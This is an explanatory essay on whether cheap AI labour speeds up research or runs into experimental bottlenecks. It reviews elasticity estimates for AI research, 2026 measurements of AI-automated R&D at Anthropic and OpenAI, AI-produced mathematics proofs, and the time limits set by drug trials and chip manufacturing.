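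| Elasticity | Highest speed-up | Cost of repeating a $100 million project if labour is 100 times cheaper | Cost if labour is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times | $34 million | $33 million |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | $16 million | $11 million |
| 0.7 | 3.9 times | $10 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.8 | 7.6 times | $8 million | $0.4 million |

So the cost of replacing an old result could fall by two thirds or by more than 99%, even if experiments get no cheaper. If AI does all the labour for free, an elasticity well below 1 is enough to make results very cheap to reproduce.

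The lowest costs are hard to believe, however. At an elasticity of 0.8, a laboratory with free labour would repeat the project with one eighty-first of the original experiments. That would shrink a drug trial from 3,000 patients to 37, which a regulator would hardly accept. An elasticity estimated from ordinary changes may not hold for such an extreme one. In the data that Growiec and colleagues used, capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century, while cheap AI could multiply the ratio of thinking to experiments many times over within a few years.

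Their measure of research capital is also imprecise, because they built it from the national accounts' figures for R&D investment, which include researchers' pay as well as equipment costs. The estimate is therefore more relevant to the argument than one based on teams of people, but it doesn't isolate experiments either.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital has been the scarcer input in research. Capital grew by 3.4% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%, but they find that the effective supply of capital still lagged behind that of labour because researchers also became more productive. In their view, finding ideas takes ever better equipment, and hiring more researchers is not necessarily the remedy. If they are right, AI adds to labour, which was already the less scarce input.

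### How new tools create work for people

The automation share may be harder to increase than AI's abilities suggest. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) raised this possibility in a published comment on Jones's paper, using particle physics as an example. As Jones summarises it, computers have enormously improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new tasks for people. For instance, when a detector records far more collisions than anyone could study, someone has to decide which ones to keep.

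In Jones's model, new human tasks would partly offset the speedup from automation. If AI took over half of what researchers do now, progress could become at most 9 times as fast. If new work then returned people to three quarters of their original share of tasks, the limit would fall to 4 times. This may be too pessimistic. Researchers might take on the new tasks because they lead to better results, and a model with a fixed range of tasks leaves out that benefit.

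Hall also examines the shares of spending that go to people and machines, which strongly affect the results. Jones's one third also includes buildings and materials. If machines accounted for only 7% of spending, as equipment and facilities do in the NCSES survey of American companies, infinitely good machines that took over no new tasks would make progress only 1.16 times as fast.

Jones suggests measuring all of this directly. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divides that work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. With a list like that for any field, researchers could compare the cost and quality of AI and human work on each task to find the automation share and the machines' productivity. They could then vary how much work goes into each task and see how the final result changes. This would give an elasticity for that field without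 relying on how well human co-authors work together.

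## AI research as a test: researchers or computing power

AI research is the field in which economists have come closest to measuring how far thinking can replace experiments. Most of its experiments are training runs, in which a researcher changes a model's design or training data, trains it on a cluster of chips and checks whether it has improved. A run takes electricity and time but no patients, permits or raw materials, so the two inputs to compare are cognitive labour and computing power. Over the past decade, computing has become far cheaper and researchers more expensive, and the way companies responded should show how easily one replaces the other.

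An AI can also design, start and interpret such an experiment without any physical lab work. If experiments hold back progress even here, they probably also hold it back in fields where experiments are slower and more physical. Much of the research on this question is also motivated by the possibility that better AI may speed up AI research itself. This could set off a rapid acceleration without any new chips, often called a software intelligence explosion.

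### What AI companies' spending implies

The first estimate comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, algorithms (the methods for building and training AI) improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is cognitive labour. *F* combines the two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The other parameters set the overall pace (*θ*), whether new ideas get harder to find (*φ*) and how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work (*λ*).

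A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *w* is researchers' pay and *r* is the price of computing. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, the company uses about *σ*% more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily take the place of computing.

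Their second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models keep growing, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

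The two versions give different results because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' pay. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if the two were good substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

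Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Elasticity between labour and computing power | Elasticity between labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price for computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay predicted from local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

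They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates how consistent the first version's results are. Its elasticity falls below 1 with a different price for computing, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

The second version has a more serious problem. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training computing, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, so the regression in effect only tests whether companies with the same training computing employed fewer people when people became relatively expensive. They didn't, but a young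 company hiring as fast as it can might not do so whatever its elasticity. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

In its favour, they argue that if raw computing is the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the first version shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. However, any error in the training figures enters both sides of the equation and could produce such a change by itself.

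The choice greatly affects what old research is worth. Suppose an AI project cost $100 million, half for people and half for computing, and labour then becomes 100 times cheaper. At an elasticity of 2.58, a rival could reproduce the result for less than $2 million by using much more labour and much less computing. At an elasticity of zero, it would cost about $50 million.

### What AI researchers expect

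The people who run these experiments mostly expect a shortage of computing power to hold them back, but they disagree about how much. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much cognitive labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

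Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two, and ten years of progress to take four or five. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. The other three gave speed-ups of between 2.5 and 10 times, depending partly on the period.

These answers imply fairly strong bottlenecks. If labour and computing start out equally important and only labour grows 900-fold, a 2-fold speed-up implies an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5, and a 20-fold speed-up implies 0.93. With an elasticity of exactly 1, progress would be 30 times as fast. The calculation ignores duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find, so the elasticity consistent with the answers could be somewhat higher.

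Most of the five said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so writing the code for more experiments would achieve little. Another listed many parts of a model that AI could improve, from its architecture to the selection of its data, but said that every change would still need testing. Faster coding would help most with small experiments, where writing the program is often the slowest part. It would help less with large ones because researchers usually fix the bugs in small trials first.

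They disagreed more about whether better thinking could reduce the need for computing power. Forethought asked how much faster experiments would go if AI always found the smallest scale at which a test would work. One researcher said 5% faster, another said 15% to 20%, and a third said 10 times as fast. Small tests can also miss an improvement. One researcher pointed out that training with human feedback, which made later language models much more useful, might not improve a model as small as GPT-2.

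Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks can't represent the field, and Forethought thinks they are most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. They were also guessing about a scenario far beyond anything they had seen. Still, they knew from daily work which parts of a project they had to wait for, which is hard to learn from company accounts.

### Do economists overestimate the bottleneck?

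Economists often estimate elasticities below 1 between labour and capital in the rest of the economy. Applied to AI research, these estimates put a low ceiling on progress. If labour and computing start out equally important and computing stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most

2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

The ceiling is 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5, nearly 6 times at 0.71 and 32 times at 0.83. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought researcher Davidson (2025) puts economists' estimates of the elasticity at about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. Davidson gives several reasons to think the elasticity in AI research is higher.

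One objection is that such estimates are unreliable even for the situations they come from and, like the one by Growiec and colleagues, are based on far smaller changes than AI could bring. This is a good reason to distrust them, but the errors could go either way. A reader of Davidson's article offers better evidence from the history of AI. Over 13 years, computing for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers were low, companies should have had far more computing than their staff could use. Davidson finds this convincing for raw computing, but less so for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

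Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that doubles its workforce needs time to reorganise before it can make good use of the extra workers, and in the long run the elasticity may be close to 1. Davidson expects fast AI to reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. But laboratories learn which ways of working are better partly by trying them, and the trials would still take as long to run. Davidson accepts that AI couldn't feasibly work out the result of a training run by pure thought, though it could in theory. AI itself runs on chips, so this would take far more computing than the experiment.

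Another reason is that economists' studies measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median estimate was six times faster. AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

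It is less clear how much choosing experiments better can help. One of Forethought's interviewees argues that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. A reader of Davidson's article objects that researchers learn which experiments are worth running by running experiments, so good judgement also depends on how many they can run. Davidson answers that copies of an AI can pool their experience. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move a field forward by one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while the AI could learn from all 1,000.

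Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Critics can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these get bigger as the best models do. Davidson points out that the world can now run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving.

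That may be true of the world without being true of any one company. As another reader notes, a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of the full scale. But small experiments don't always show what works at large scale. Epoch AI credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and finds that some improvements bring little benefit or even do harm without enough computing power.

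Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 times is implausible, because unlimited thinking could improve so many things. Forethought's interviews give this only limited support, since just one of the five interviewees mentioned a figure above 10 for overall progress. But they were imagining AI of human ability, and more capable AI might do better.

A thought experiment from the comments provides a stronger argument. A company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think at a tenth of normal speed and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If it would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better staff stopped exactly at the level of today's researchers. The best reply is that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas today's researchers keep asking for more. Their requests show that computing power is scarce, but not that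 better thinking would achieve little.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers could write better software around a model, improve its training data or fine-tune it for particular tasks. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by computing power. Another expected diminishing returns from such work once the easy gains were gone, unless computing power also grew.

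Davidson puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and sees a 10–40% chance that, without new hardware, a year of software progress could improve AI as much as 100,000 times more training computing power would. Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If they can, AI can get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well and running them quickly; otherwise, more thinking mainly adds to the experiments waiting for chips.

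Whitfill still considered the question open a year after publishing the first estimates. A July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes work by Whitfill and eight other economists on possible bottlenecks in experiments, data and the computing used to train and run AI. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

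### Computing power for the AI researchers themselves

An elasticity between researchers and computing does not account for the chips that AI researchers themselves need. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli asks whether AI labour can replace human labour fast enough to make progress accelerate without more chips or people. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as computing power and omits the computing used for experiments, so its results cannot settle whether experiments are the bottleneck.

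The paper separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If they learn to do more kinds of work but each still needs as much computing, the company spreads the same 1,000 over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more of them, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace of research. A lasting acceleration requires progress on both capability and efficiency.

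Tadepalli estimates from past trends that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 that the acceleration requires. Capability exceeds its threshold by a much wider margin. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The ranges are partly a matter of choice and the data behind them are weak, so the 49% is not the probability that the acceleration will happen.

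Machine thinking is therefore cheap but limited. A company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments, so if chips are short, extra machine thinking reduces the number of experiments it can run. Forethought's scenario avoided this conflict by giving the AI copies their own chips.

### Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

AI companies now let AI do a good part of their own research, which makes the question less hypothetical. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it.

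This is close to a direct measure of how many human research tasks AI has taken over, and it is rising fast. It is a poor measure of bottlenecks because it counts only staff time. The share could reach 100% even if a lack of chips still delayed every project. In Jones's model, AI that takes over a quarter of human tasks could speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 4, depending on how good it is at them. People can also become a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human review of AI-written code is already one at Anthropic.

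METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, judging by a combined index of benchmarks (as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and it saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

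This is the best evidence so far that cheaper cognitive labour can speed up research considerably before a shortage of experiments stops it. But a speed-up of about 2 times is compatible even with an elasticity of 0.5. Growth in computing power for experiments could also have sped up separately from growth in computing power for training. Outsiders can't examine the finding on bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply to METR, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the reply.

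METR also found that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model believed it made them 12 times as productive on average. If that were true, and AI's contribution made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, the elasticity between labour and computing would be just under 0.5, again assuming the two were equally important at the start. But if people had become only three times as productive, the same speed-up would imply an elasticity of about 1. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and in an earlier note METR (2026) urged caution about such reports and about counting lines of code. Without a better measure of how much useful thinking AI adds, researchers can't infer the strength of the bottleneck from the gap between individual productivity and overall progress.

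A more controlled test compares people and AI by what they spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR added up the costs of human labour, running the AI and computing for experiments in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly optimised program. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained only about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result shows that progress can stay expensive even when ideas are cheap, once the easy improvements are gone. It can't show whether the models lacked good ideas or enough experiments to find them.

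OpenAI has published another measure of progress, its models' pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first main stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's plot then shows it falling much faster in 2026.

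That is strong evidence against the idea that this part of AI research had reached a ceiling, although the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. It isn't evidence that thinking alone removed the limit, since OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. OpenAI still thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but OpenAI argues that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. In those cases, they presumably had enough computing power to test the idea but hadn't thought of it.

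Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in AI's abilities has come more from better algorithms than from computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than public estimates typically assumed. Better methods can therefore advance the frontier without ever-larger training runs. But the total for training a finished model doesn't include the computing used in experiments to design it, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

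Kaplan's data also support Davidson's argument that AI can improve in several ways. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks, can raise ability without changing that loss. At large scale it also takes a lot of computing power, so developers who use it to avoid another pretraining run may still need many chips.

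Even if experiments limit progress at the frontier, old results in AI can become cheap to reproduce. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival who waits two years and has access to the newer methods needs only a thirty-sixth of the original computing power. Experiments therefore get cheaper here, unlike in the earlier calculation for a $100 million project.

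## Mathematics, drugs and chips: how much each field depends on experiments

AI researchers can expect their experiments to get cheaper, but drug trials still need patients, and chip factories still need machines that take a year or more to arrive. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. In pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, reasoning alone can settle a question. In physics, several theories may be possible on paper, and only an experiment can decide between them. Mathematics should therefore show how cheap reasoning affects a field that needs little else.

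### Mathematics after proofs became cheap

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results in the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any one year. The most famous result of the wave is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's internal models.

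Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can come from a long search without any general insight.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 problems. OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the computing for each problem cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions in an earlier batch took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices.

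These figures exclude failed attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, or more if the model spent longer on the problems it failed to solve. For comparison, $11,000 pays an R&D employee at an American company for a little over two weeks. Experts had worked on many of the problems for decades without solving them.

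AI has also sped up much of the work of checking proofs, which could otherwise have become the new bottleneck because referees may need months to read a long proof. Once someone has translated a proof into a programming language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Anthropic had expected translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but its agents finished in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

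In October, Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Scientific American, the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Axiom's account, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, says that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, needed 24 days, or about one day for every 625 pages. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company has since converted the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry.

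People still have to confirm that the computer version of a problem matches the original, and many results don't yet have a computer version. The Economist's *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 results with a complete one, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%.

### What happened to the value of a proof

Hardly anyone has ever sold a proof, so there is no market price to track. One exception is that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for solving each of seven problems. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The reward for nearly all other proofs was credit, which helps a mathematician get a job, a grant or a medal.

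In mathematics, credit goes to whoever is first, and an example in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) shows how fragile this system is. Bessis, a former research mathematician, once announced a new theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, never wrote down the proof, and now thinks the announcement removed everyone else's reason to write it up. AI can now produce hundreds of such announcements in a day, and mathematicians seem to be reacting. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case AI companies collect them, and that others publish too early to avoid being beaten to a result.

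Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal raised a larger worry in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they usually had to invent methods that worked elsewhere, and they trained students and found new questions on the way. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of progress. An AI can produce the solution without most of these benefits. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will deprive mathematicians of the problems that used to lead them to new ideas.

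Proof and understanding used to be joint products, like wool and mutton, because mathematicians came to understand a result by working out its proof. Proofs have since become far cheaper to produce, but understanding them still takes people's time. The Economist expects mathematicians to need years to work out what OpenAI's papers contain, as many are over 100 pages long.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. No single person could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, he says, and it may likewise take a whole community to interpret what an AI has found. This is a fair point about the past, but it doesn't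 answer the worry about incentives, because the people who spent decades on the classification got credit for finding it, and those who explain an AI's proof may get much less.

The new results still have little practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct use for any of the 372, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them. Aaronson adds that people could leave the understanding and applying to AI, if they are happy to. The medallists' objection is therefore strongest if the goal is human understanding, since someone who only wants a faster algorithm has lost nothing.

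The claim that results become cheap to reproduce is nearly true in mathematics, at least for problems that AI can solve. The theorems are as useful as ever, but being the person who proves them has become less valuable, and good questions and clear explanations have become relatively scarcer.

### Where scientists say they are held up

Most scientists can't finish their work at a desk. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% a shrinking one.

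In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering the share was closer to a third.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. In computer science, verifying may mean reading code, but in biology it often means running a laboratory experiment.

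How scientists use AI is consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are probably more optimistic about AI than most.

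The hours saved, the backlogs and the bottlenecks are all self-reported, and companies that sell AI took part in both studies. A growing backlog shows that ideas now arrive faster than laboratories can test them, but the extra ideas may still be useful if laboratories can tell which are the most promising and test those.

Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though most are probably worth considering. He added that AI could help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. But about half of the scientists said AI had encouraged them to choose safer projects. If AI makes the obvious next step easier to plan, a longer list of ideas may contain few that would change much.

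### The stages of drug development

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and test them in animals. Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, often in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

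The figures in the table come from *How to improve R&D productivity*, which Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. They are old, but they break down the early stages in unusual detail. The costs include spending on failed projects, and about nine drugs enter phase 1 for each one that reaches the market.

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing | Cost per approved drug, $ million | Could more thinking shorten it? |
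|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% | 24 | Yes, mostly |
| Choosing the promising ones | 1.5 | 75% | 49 | Yes, mostly |
| Improving them | 2 | 85% | 146 | Partly, if chemists make fewer versions |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% | 62 | A little |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 128 | A little |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 185 | A little |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 235 | A little |
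| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% | 44 | Partly, through better paperwork |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years and costs $873 million. The first three stages account for 4.5 of those years and a quarter of the money. If AI made these stages instant and free, which would require eliminating their laboratory work too, a drug would still take nine years and cost $654 million.

Even nine years may be too short. In 2019 Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo of MIT published *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, based on about 406,000 records of trials from 2000 to 2015. The median trial lasted 1.6 years in phase 1, 2.9 years in phase 2 and 3.8 years in phase 3. At those lengths, one trial per phase, run in sequence, would take 8.3 years, compared with 6.5 years in the table. AI can help to write the plan for a trial and find hospitals with suitable patients,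 but measuring how many patients are alive after three years still takes three years.

Thinking can help much more by preventing failures. Only about a third of drugs pass phase 2, often because the biological idea behind them was wrong. If better ideas doubled the pass rate to 68%, a company would need half as many candidates at every stage up to phase 2, and the cost of an approved drug would fall to $576 million. That would save more than making all the design work free, but the trials would still take as long.

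Some evidence suggests that knowing more in advance helps. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development if human genetics supported the choice of target. However, researchers obtained the genetic evidence by reading the DNA of very large numbers of people and following their health, which took years of measurement.

Drugs designed with AI are also quick to design and slow to test. The company Insilico Medicine says it took about 18 months to get from a new target for a lung disease to a molecule ready for safety tests, compared with the more than four years shown in the table. The work began around 2019, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in 71 patients in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity improved by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging,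 but the trial was too small for approval. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules under development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. It will take years to find out whether they fail less often than other drugs.

### Chips and the problem of yield

More thinking can greatly reduce the time a company needs to design a chip, but not the time it needs to make one. Engineers already design chips on computers, and Mehta notes that they use the same kind of formal checking as mathematicians to confirm that a design works.

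| Stage | Time and cost | Could more thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | A year or more; up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, mostly |
| Building the factory | 2 to 4 years; $10 billion to $25 billion | Partly, through better planning |
| Getting the most advanced printing machines | 12 to 18 months; about $300 million each | Hardly, unless their maker expands |
| Raising the yield | 1 to 2 years of trial production | Partly, if engineers need fewer trial runs |
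| Making each batch of wafers | Several months | Hardly |

These stages overlap because a company orders machines while builders are still pouring concrete. The concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. The printing machines all come from one Dutch company, ASML, whose suppliers need time to grind lenses and mirrors and expand their workshops.

Yield is the fraction of chips that work. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, each of which can ruin it. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, the yield after 1,000 steps would be only 37%. If each step ruined one in ten thousand, the yield would be 90%.

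Engineers can't find the right settings by calculation alone because the steps affect one another. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Dirt, worn machines and uneven materials can produce similar faults, and the sensors may not have recorded the cause. Some problems appear only when a factory makes a thousand wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a day. So engineers run a batch of wafers, measure the defects, change some settings and run another. An AI that interpreted every measurement perfectly would still have to wait for each batch to finish.

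How much time AI could save depends on the number of rounds of trials. Suppose a batch takes three months, the analysis takes another month, and a factory needs six rounds to reach a good yield. Instant analysis would cut the total from two years to 18 months. If the AI also designed the trials well enough that the factory needed only three rounds, it would be ready in nine months.

Chip engineers can already give wafers in the same batch different settings, or run only the few steps they are unsure about. Cheap cognitive labour would let them plan many more such tests and search old production data for patterns nobody had time to look for. The gain would be worth a lot of money, because a $20 billion factory written off over five years costs its owner more than $300 million a month, whether or not its chips work. Cheaper cognitive labour would therefore make the equipment more productive,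 and an engineer who can save a trial run is worth more when each run costs so much.

Even if more accurate analysis halved the time each new factory took to reach a good yield, the world's output of advanced chips could grow only about as fast as companies built factories and equipped them with chip-printing machines.

### Cheaper and faster experiments

Scientists can partly reduce the waiting times in both tables by choosing more informative tests, simulating some of them, running others in parallel, or having robots do them.

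Simulation has already replaced many experiments in some areas. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it in minutes, usually well enough to be useful. Codreanu and colleagues list more than 2,600 specialised models of this kind, for tasks from materials discovery to weather forecasting, and the scientists they surveyed use such models about as much as AI coding assistants. But AlphaFold was trained on some 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades. Few comparable datasets exist on how drugs behave in the human body, which limits what a model can learn about it.

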